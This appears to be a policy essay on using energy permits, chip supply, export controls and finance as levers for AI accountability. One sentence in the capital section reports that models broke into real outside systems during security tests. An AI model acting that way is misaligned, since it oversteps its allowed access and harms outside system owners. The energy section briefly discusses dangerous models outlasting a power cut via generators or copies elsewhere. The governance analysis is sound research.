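The two Texas halts were more effective together than either was alone, because a site with gas turbines still needs an air permit. The August halt on grid connections probably didn't apply to data centres that would never connect to ERCOT's grid, or to those in the about 50 counties that ERCOT doesn't serve, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The September halt on permits obstructed both ways around the August halt. They reopened when permits resumed in November, even though ERCOT's own halt seemed to remain in place. SpaceX,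 which owns xAI, was one of the first companies to benefit, receiving an air permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

### What the refusals won

Opponents have made the most progress on electricity bills. New York has told its utility regulator to make data centres pay more for their energy or supply their own. Staff at the Texas commission have proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. On 3 December Trump signed a law that requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources.

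The same law that may give households some protection from higher bills also makes it harder for opponents to stop data centres. It gives them less time to challenge projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to stop construction, according to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*.

New York also wants developers to pay into funds for local services and grid improvements, and would give unions a role in negotiations over hiring and pay. Much of this depends on rules the state has not yet written. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the moratorium, calls the grid fund a "slush fund". In northern Virginia, Amazon abandoned four planned data centres after a public outcry, and the land will be used for housing.

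Texas obtained the most information. In an audit, the state asked developers about their tax breaks, water and power use, plans to limit noise, and owners, and threatened to deny a grid connection to those that didn't comply. By early November ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The proposed contract would add continuing duties, including submitting to audits by ERCOT and the commission's staff. This is close to accountability, but the state had not published the answers when permits resumed, and Public Citizen, a campaign group, complained that communities couldn't see the findings.

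None of these settlements and rules changed how an AI company trains, tests or releases its models, and few opponents had asked for that. Data Center Watch's first report found that they mainly objected to higher bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. A company can meet all of those objections by paying more, using less water or moving, without changing how it develops its models.

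Local officials might also struggle to use permits to demand AI safety measures. If a zoning board refused a permit because a company hadn't published its safety tests, it would probably have to show in court that zoning law allows refusal for that reason. Developers are already suing over ordinary refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The applicant is also often a property developer that doesn't control the models its tenant will run. A state legislature could solve the legal problem by making AI safety a condition of a permit or grid connection, but it would still need a way to bind the tenant.

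### Energy regulation as a lever for AI safety

Some people concerned with AI safety propose attaching conditions to large electricity connections. A company that asks for a very large connection would have to state who will use the site, whether they will train or run frontier models there, and how the operator can shut the site down. A separate authority with expertise in AI would check the answers. Sites that passed could connect sooner or receive a more reliable supply, while others would have to wait. In an emergency, the grid operator could reduce the power or cut it off.

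Each part has some precedent. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has a separate rate for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency computing. If it finds within five years of connection that a customer has switched to this use, it can apply different cost rules. Utilities often wait for a building or fire inspector's approval before they turn on the power, so they are used to relying on another body's judgement. The Texas audit shows that most developers will answer detailed questions when their grid connection depends on it.

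A few questions about AI would add little to the cost of that audit, and a long delay could cost a developer a great deal. A regulator would learn from the answers where companies train and run frontier models, which it may not otherwise know.

Using electricity to control what happens inside the building would be much harder. A meter measures a site's power use, which isn't enough to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. A company could describe frontier training as general cloud computing, divide it among several sites or run it on private gas turbines. When an operator applies, it may not know who its tenants will be, and they may change afterwards. Inspectors would therefore need access to records of the computing itself, as in Belfield's proposals for chips and data centres.

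Cutting the power is also a crude response to a dangerous model. The same building may serve hospitals, banks or emergency services, so the regulator would need to know in advance which machines it could safely stop. The model might keep running on the site's own generators, or at another data centre if the company had copied it there. Texas designed its emergency authority to protect the grid for a few hours in a storm, and its grid operator has no expertise in judging whether an AI model is safe.

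## Chips: who could stop the supply, and on what terms

Electricity regulators can't see what a data centre's machines are computing. Chips are closer to the computing, and they come from far fewer places. A developer can ask hundreds of counties for a site, but nearly every advanced AI chip depends on one Dutch machine maker, one Taiwanese manufacturer and three memory makers. If anyone can stop the whole industry from growing, it is probably one of these companies or a government that licenses its exports.

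### The four stages of supply

According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the only tools that can print features smaller than seven nanometres. ASML sells them to chip makers, not to AI companies. SK Hynix, for example, placed a record $7.9 billion order in March 2026. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip makers would keep using the machines they already had, so AI companies might not notice a shortage for a year or more.

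TSMC uses these machines to make the chips that Nvidia and others design, and packages them with memory. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could restrict them without restricting the chips in phones or cars. But AI chips are very expensive, so TSMC would lose far more than one 400,000th of its revenue.

Of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. The South Korean government could stop supply from both Korean companies with one decision, so the two rivals would not have to agree to act together.

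Design is the easiest stage to replace, because Nvidia already has several rivals.

| Stage | Main makers | Time a newcomer would need | Governments that could stop exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, with more than 90% of the most advanced market | Longest, possibly decades | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, dominant in advanced chips | Many years | Taiwan; the United States, for chips that its technology rules cover |
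| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for a fourth maker; less if one of the three has spare capacity | South Korea; the United States for Micron |
| Chip design | Nvidia dominant, with several rivals | Shortest, because buyers already use alternatives | United States |

The time estimates are rough because no newcomer has yet caught up at the first two stages. According to Belfield, the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and its near-monopolies still earn high margins even though other companies keep trying to compete. In 2024 he thought China was years, if not decades, from having a complete chain of its own.

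While chips are scarce, a supplier can refuse one customer and lose little revenue, because another will buy the chips. The investment bank Jefferies expected new American export rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang left in November 2026, replied that the rules would not affect total revenue because the backlog of orders was so long. Nvidia could therefore turn away an AI company that refused to admit auditors and sell the chips to that company's rivals without losing much revenue. But Nvidia has no obvious reason to demand audits, and it invests in some of its customers.

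### Why researchers think chips can be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of how governments could use this supply chain. It compares computing power with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of an AI model, and identifies four differences that matter to a regulator.

- **Detectable:** a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
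- **Excludable:** a seller can keep a physical chip from someone, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it again.
- **Quantifiable:** a regulator can count chips and calculate how much computing they can do.
- **Concentrated:** a few companies control several of the steps needed to make them.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Belfield is one of the paper's main authors, so his own proposals extend this argument rather than supporting it independently. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the authors disagreed about which of the policies they describe are desirable.

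Counting chips doesn't measure danger directly. A small, specialised model might be dangerous, for example in military use, while a huge data centre might be used only to select adverts. Sastry and colleagues therefore want chip rules to exempt small-scale computing and to apply only where the risk justifies controls in advance. They also warn that such rules could expose private data and trade secrets, and could concentrate power in whoever allocates chips. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that last risk easy to imagine.

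The same controls could also support an outright refusal to supply chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They expect that governments will need it for a worldwide halt that could last decades. Controls on specialised chips could be part of it, but the paper lists whether governing compute is viable among about 400 open research questions. An AI company may cooperate with a registry that keeps it supplied, but it may be less willing to do so if it expects officials to use the registry to shut it down.

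### How conditional access would work

Belfield and Sastry and colleagues describe most of the parts of a system that would supply chips only to companies that accept oversight. In order, the steps would be:

1. **Registration.** Every advanced chip has a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappears, its last registered holder is responsible, and inspectors check a random sample.
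2. **Reporting.** Data-centre owners report large computing jobs, and developers announce frontier training runs in advance. An auditor can test these reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.
3. **Licensing.** A regulator allows a developer to accumulate more chips once it has met the conditions, such as a risk assessment or an independent safety test.
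4. **Refusal.** A developer that breaks the conditions can't buy the next generation. Belfield considers this a serious penalty because chips become outdated within years or even months, so a company can't stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

A company that is refused new chips can still use the ones it has already installed. Sastry and colleagues discuss controlling those through hardware that limits how many chips can work together, requires several parties' approval for a risky training run, or lets a regulator enforce rules remotely. Some of this technology still needs fundamental research, and a remote switch would also be a tempting target for hackers.

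A company could evade the system at each step. It could buy chips through a front company or from a country outside the system, rent chips that somebody else has registered, or disguise or split up its training runs, as it could to avoid conditions on electricity. Sastry and colleagues expect controls to encourage all of this, as well as the development of separate supply chains. More efficient algorithms would also let a company do more with the chips it can still get.

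An American rule that took effect in November 2026 already uses several of these steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

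The rule also covers some obvious ways of evading it. It counts linked data centres together, and it requires a new licence if a data centre takes on restricted customers after the chips arrive. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers and keep records, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Operators that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a company can't get round the rule by training a model abroad on a Chinese firm's behalf.

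Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if each shipment is included in a monthly report. The report lists the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product, the quantity and the destination. A government could add a question about safety tests to the same form.

Making the answer a condition of supply would be harder. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how carefully it develops AI. Export rules also don't cover chips that Nvidia sells to an American company for use in Texas, and most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. Even the new rule may go further than the law allows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover selling computing as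 a service, and had supported a bill to expand its powers. Setting conditions on OpenAI's or Google's access to chips would therefore probably require a new law.

### Four years of refusing China

The United States has withheld advanced chips from China since October 2022, the longest and largest test so far of refusing to supply them. The original aim was to slow China's military modernisation, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rules to less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through intermediaries.

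In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and tried to ration chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access, gave arms-embargoed countries none, and set national limits for dozens of countries in between. A company from the middle group could obtain more than six times its country's allowance if it earned a security certificate, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). This was the closest the United States has come to making access to chips conditional, but the conditions concerned security and trade with embargoed countries, not accountability to the public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026.

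Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. From January 2026 BIS considered applications to export Nvidia's H200, an older chip that can still train large models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them. Washington approved about ten Chinese companies, each for up to 75,000 chips. By mid-May none had received any, and Beijing was discouraging the purchases.

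#### What the controls achieved

Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market and lost almost all of it. Chinese companies were still so short of advanced chips that they rented them abroad on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while Chinese companies rented time in data centres there. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, speaking on ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* in January 2025, said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

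Renting also made smuggling less necessary. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found only a fairly small and insignificant amount of chip diversion. Nobody can measure smuggling well, because successful smuggling goes undetected, but the scale of the legal rental market suggests that renting was the more important gap. That gap stayed open for four years after the first controls, which shows that people organising a refusal to supply can overlook the buyer's fastest substitute for years.

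Chinese companies also worked harder on their own chips. By December 2025 Huawei's Ascend 910C was still slower than Nvidia's best products but increasingly good enough for many uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. American officials seem to have concluded that a total refusal to sell was speeding up this work. They hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs.

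Beijing refused to cooperate with this plan. It supported Huawei and other local chip designers, considered letting companies import chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, and restricted H200 shipments. It was also reportedly worried that the chips might acquire hidden vulnerabilities while passing through the United States (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That month Nvidia stopped shipping them without explanation, after selling China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in a single quarter.

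China thus used two of the responses that Emerson expected from the weaker side of a relationship, looking for other sources of chips and reducing its own interest in American ones. It also had little reason to trust the American supply, because US policy had moved from refusal to permission in three years, and a company that built its products around the H200 could lose access again.

The effect on Chinese AI models is less clear. More than two years after the first controls, DeepSeek's R1 still caught up with leading American models. But matching a model in tests takes much less computing than serving it to hundreds of millions of people, and the demand for rented chips suggests Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they could buy. R1 is also only one model from early in this period. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been further ahead.

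#### What this says about American companies

An American AI company would find some of these responses harder to copy, because it can't order banks to finance a national chip industry or competitors to buy local chips. A company that TSMC refused to supply would probably need longer than China to build an alternative, unless the American government helped.

The controls also had a different aim. A Chinese developer couldn't regain access to chips by publishing its safety tests or admitting an auditor, because the rules depended on where it was headquartered. Four years of controls show that a government can make advanced chips scarce for a large group of buyers, though with many leaks. They don't show whether those buyers would have accepted oversight in return for chips, because nobody offered them that choice.

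### Whether a supplier country could set terms

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each try to offer American companies that choice. Their governments control exports from their territory, and the United States can't legally require them to approve a shipment. It claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, but it can use that authority only to block sales by TSMC.

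The Netherlands would find it hard to target particular AI companies by refusing to export ASML's machines. The machines go to TSMC, which makes chips for Google, Nvidia and many others, and Nvidia's customers rent their chips to one another. A refusal would slow all of them, including any that had accepted every condition. To be more selective, the Dutch government would have to make TSMC promise to supply only companies that admit auditors, and then check that it kept the promise. The new American rule on rented chips similarly makes suppliers investigate their customers' customers. But the American government can threaten to cut violators off from American technology, and it has a large agency to investigate them.

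Taiwan is better placed because it could attach the condition directly to finished chips, but it is also more exposed to American retaliation. It relies on the United States for weapons and for help against a possible Chinese attack, and South Korea hosts American troops. Belfield attributes these countries' support for the controls on China partly to their alliances with the United States. The same alliances would discourage them from imposing controls on Google.

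The United States has several ways to retaliate. When China expanded its controls on rare earths in October 2025, Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). In November 2026 his administration announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners. Under the rule on rented chips, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions. A tariff on everything Taiwan sells to the United States could cost Taiwan much more than an American AI company would lose by admitting an auditor.

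A coalition of governments could share this risk. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers work at different stages and cannot replace each other, so any one of their governments could cause a shortage alone. The governments would need to act together mainly to protect themselves. Washington could respond by offering one of them a lower tariff in return for leaving. A coalition that included the United States, as Belfield proposes, would be much stronger, but the American companies would then answer mostly to their own government.

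The response would depend largely on what the coalition asked for. If it wanted reports of serious incidents, the companies might prefer to comply, and the American government might not think the matter worth a trade war. But the government would almost certainly retaliate against a demand to stop training larger models, which would threaten what it regards as a national priority.

### Rare earths and helium

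China has shown that a supplier country can win a concession from Washington. In 2024 it produced 91% of the world's refined rare earth metals for powerful magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produced 99% of the world's gallium, which some power and radio chips need. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and began to restrict seven rare earths in April 2025. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value.

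Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce within weeks. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In return, the United States reportedly delayed its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export controls to companies half-owned by a blacklisted firm (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). China has since extended both suspensions into January 2027. Its exporters still need licences, so it can tighten supply again without a new law. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that a ban on sales to American military users also remains in force (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

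China used its trade controls to get relief from other trade controls, so the dispute did not make AI companies more accountable. China also has a much larger economy than Taiwan or the Netherlands and could answer American tariffs with its own. There is little sign that the dispute slowed AI companies. Gallium prices rose sharply after the first restrictions in 2023, but American developers more than doubled the pace of data-centre construction in the year from mid-2025. The widest controls might have done more harm, but China suspended them before their effects became clear.

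The helium shortage of 2026 lasted much longer. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and have no good substitute for it. Production at Ras Laffan in Qatar stopped on 2 March after Iranian strikes, removing about 30% of the world's helium supply. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). In July China worsened the shortage by temporarily banning helium exports.

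Even so, chip makers seem to have kept working. Helium spot prices had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, but American helium exports had risen by 70%. The American share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases grew from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company closing a plant. SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. The company had a motive to reassure its customers, but the lack of any reported closure in eight months supports its claim.

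The factories withstood a severe shortage because their stocks lasted until they found other sellers. Helium is also probably a small part of a chip's cost, so they could keep operating while paying three times the price. A single supplier can therefore have little leverage even when factories cannot do without what it sells. However, the switch to other sellers has given the United States more power over Taiwan. If Taiwan restricted chip exports to American companies, Washington could restrict the helium that Taiwan needs to make chips.

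### How the buyers protect themselves

AI companies can also reduce their dependence on any one chip supplier. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium give their users an alternative to Nvidia, which limits the price Nvidia can charge and any conditions it might set. A specialist developer that rents TPUs gains less independence than Google does, because it then relies on Google, which is also its competitor.

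Companies that design their own chips still depend on the rest of the supply chain. TSMC also manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia's rivals, and those chips need memory from the same three companies. If Google moved all its work from Nvidia's chips to its own, Nvidia would lose its leverage over Google, while TSMC and the government of Taiwan would keep theirs. Chinese companies have had more reason to replace foreign manufacturing as well, because American rules also restrict what foreign factories can make for them.

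Buying from several suppliers works better for gases and memory than for lithography. Polar Semiconductor, a chip maker in Minnesota, buys helium from three sellers, and only one restricted its deliveries during the shortage. A memory buyer can also spread its orders among several makers if the others have spare capacity. When they don't, large customers reserve supplies years ahead. Western Digital, which makes hard drives for data centres, had already sold its entire output for 2026 and signed some agreements that run through 2028.

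Long contracts of this kind protect a buyer if a supplier backs out, because the supplier would have to pay damages. Google's $924 billion of purchase commitments would make a sudden refusal by private suppliers expensive for many companies at once. But the contracts protect buyers less against government action. QatarEnergy declared force majeure after the strikes, which released it from its obligation to deliver helium, and an export ban would probably release a chip maker in the same way.

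## Capital: whether investors and lenders can set conditions

A long contract for chips protects an AI company only while the company can pay. Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising profits to build with, so they must keep raising money from lenders and investors. Any of them can refuse, or ask for a change in conduct in return.

### How much the developers need

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published leaked figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times confirmed. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. About $17.2 billion went to Microsoft for cloud services and research support, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Financials Leaked* (2026). The net loss was $38.5 billion, but much of it involved no cash. This was because OpenAI's investors had held convertible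 rights instead of ordinary shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as a debt that grew whenever OpenAI's value did. Without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The 2026 figures come mostly from unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than an earlier figure, and another $40 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI still had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so if these forecasts are right, it could probably last until the end of 2027 without raising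 more money.

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, for which the company is legally liable. Waters's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the company's operations produced $6.57 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, while investors and lenders supplied $110.74 billion. Anthropic has also promised to spend far more money than it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Not all of this is firm, since about $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

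| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | More than $100 billion | $131.8 billion |
| Spending commitments | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, as Sam Altman put it in November 2025 | $900.9 billion up to 2045 |
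| New money in 2026 | $122 billion in March and about $15 billion in November | About $95 billion privately, then $107.3 billion in November |
| Public offering | Filed confidentially in June; expected in 2027 | Trading since 19 November |
| Basis of the figures | Unnamed sources, except the commitments, the March funding and the June filing, which OpenAI made public | Mostly the company's prospectus |

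A company with enough cash can keep operating for a time if investors and lenders refuse it more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds from the public sale at about $79.4 billion. Suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together with the cash Anthropic held in September, these sums come to about $237 billion, more than three times what falls due within the year. Investors therefore had much more leverage over Anthropic in early November, before the sale, than they will have in 2027. Anthropic will still need about $214 billion more by the end of 2030, from customers or investors.

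Investors seem to have used their leverage to bargain over price. Saini and Wang (2026) report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing financial details. OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and had raised about half that amount at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) cites claims by people close to the deal that OpenAI had pressed existing investors hard to contribute again. This suggests that OpenAI really needed the money, but the reported terms don't include any demand about safety.

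Selling shares to the public did make Anthropic disclose its risks. American securities law requires a company to describe the risks that matter to investors, and buyers can sue if the description misleads them. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 94 pages. The section describes cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and estimates that 5–7% of the year's revenue came from customers who turned out to be violating its usage policies. OpenAI does not yet have to publish anything similar. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026 because of AI safety concerns, a decision that also postpones this disclosure.

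These duties protect the buyers of shares. A company that fully describes a danger has complied, even if it does nothing about it.

### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the company capped what investors could earn. SoftBank wanted ordinary shares in a for-profit company, with no cap on their value, and it could cut the total investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at stake was more than OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

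This was a strong threat by the four tests. Few other investors could have supplied $20 billion at short notice, SoftBank could act alone, and it would have been easy to check whether OpenAI had complied. But the demand concerned SoftBank's own returns.

The deadline also helped others whose consent OpenAI needed. Microsoft could block the conversion, as the AI Now Institute noted in 2025. It received about 27% of the new company and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, asked for conditions on how the company is governed. Under the terms they accepted, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI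 must also notify the Delaware attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer's need for money leading to duties that concern accountability. Two public officials obtained these duties without investing any money, because OpenAI could not get the consent it needed from anyone else and stood to lose billions if they took too long. Enforcement is the weak point, because the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit and outsiders may therefore never learn how often it has considered stopping a release.

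### Votes and board seats

Shareholders can try to change a company by voting. This is nearly hopeless at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry about 61% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet. Shareholders at several large companies have still voted on proposals about AI.

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
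|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation and generative AI | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation and generative AI | About 17% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation and generative AI | About 18% |
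| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | About 36% |

All six proposals failed. Meta's received 17% of the total vote, but about 44% of the 39% of votes not held by Zuckerberg, assuming that every share voted and he opposed it. Microsoft, Apple and Netflix have no controlling founder, yet most of their shareholders also voted no. Even a majority vote in favour would usually have been advisory. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot, which makes proposals easier to exclude.

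Shareholders have even less say at Anthropic. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that most strategic partners hold a class of share with no vote. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits.

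Anthropic set up its governance partly so that investors couldn't push it to go faster. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The same arrangement protects him from investors who want him to go slower or publish more. A pension fund that dislikes a release can sell its shares or complain, but it can't replace the people who approved the release. The trust's members, whom public shareholders don't choose, can replace most of the board, so they are better placed than any investor to hold Anthropic's managers to account.

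### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces that the same three companies run.

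Each of the three could threaten Anthropic's computing and its sales at once, and Google and Amazon could also refuse to invest again. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depends on them heavily. But they have tied themselves to Anthropic's growth, so a supplier that cut it off would hurt itself. If a dispute took 10% off Anthropic's value, Google and Amazon would each lose more than $10 billion on their Anthropic shares alone. Google would also risk its minimum payments, and it has promised to cover $19 billion of Anthropic's rent in Kentucky if Anthropic becomes insolvent, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*.

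The conditions these investors set mostly reward growth. Google and AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic to leases on their equipment or to bringing it into service, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a similar plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with a portion for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems that OpenAI installed. Under such terms, a developer that paused its building would lose funding.

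Under a March 2026 agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic may pay some of its equipment rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so every $85 of debt would buy $100 worth of shares. Amodei has promised to take as long as necessary, but if Anthropic held back a model for six months and missed its revenue conditions as a result, it would face both penalties.

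The method isn't limited to revenue. A supplier could charge a lower rate to a developer that admits an independent auditor than to one that doesn't. The more likely obstacle is Broadcom's interest in selling chips, since an audit that delayed a model could also delay the next order.

### What lenders can write into a contract

A lender's main tool is the covenant, a promise in a loan contract. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can usually charge more, refuse the next instalment or demand early repayment. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how bank supervisors escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and a covenant lets a private lender escalate in a similar way. They also say that an AI laboratory shouldn't pay its supervisors, and point out that Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company. A lender could meet this requirement by choosing and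 paying the auditor itself.

In October 2026 a group that included Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. If the contract had added a quarter of a percentage point to the interest whenever Anthropic refused an agreed safety audit, refusing would have cost about $158 million a year, more than the $100 million cost of an audit in the earlier invented example. The borrower is a new company that leases the equipment to Anthropic, so the lease would have to pass the condition on to Anthropic.

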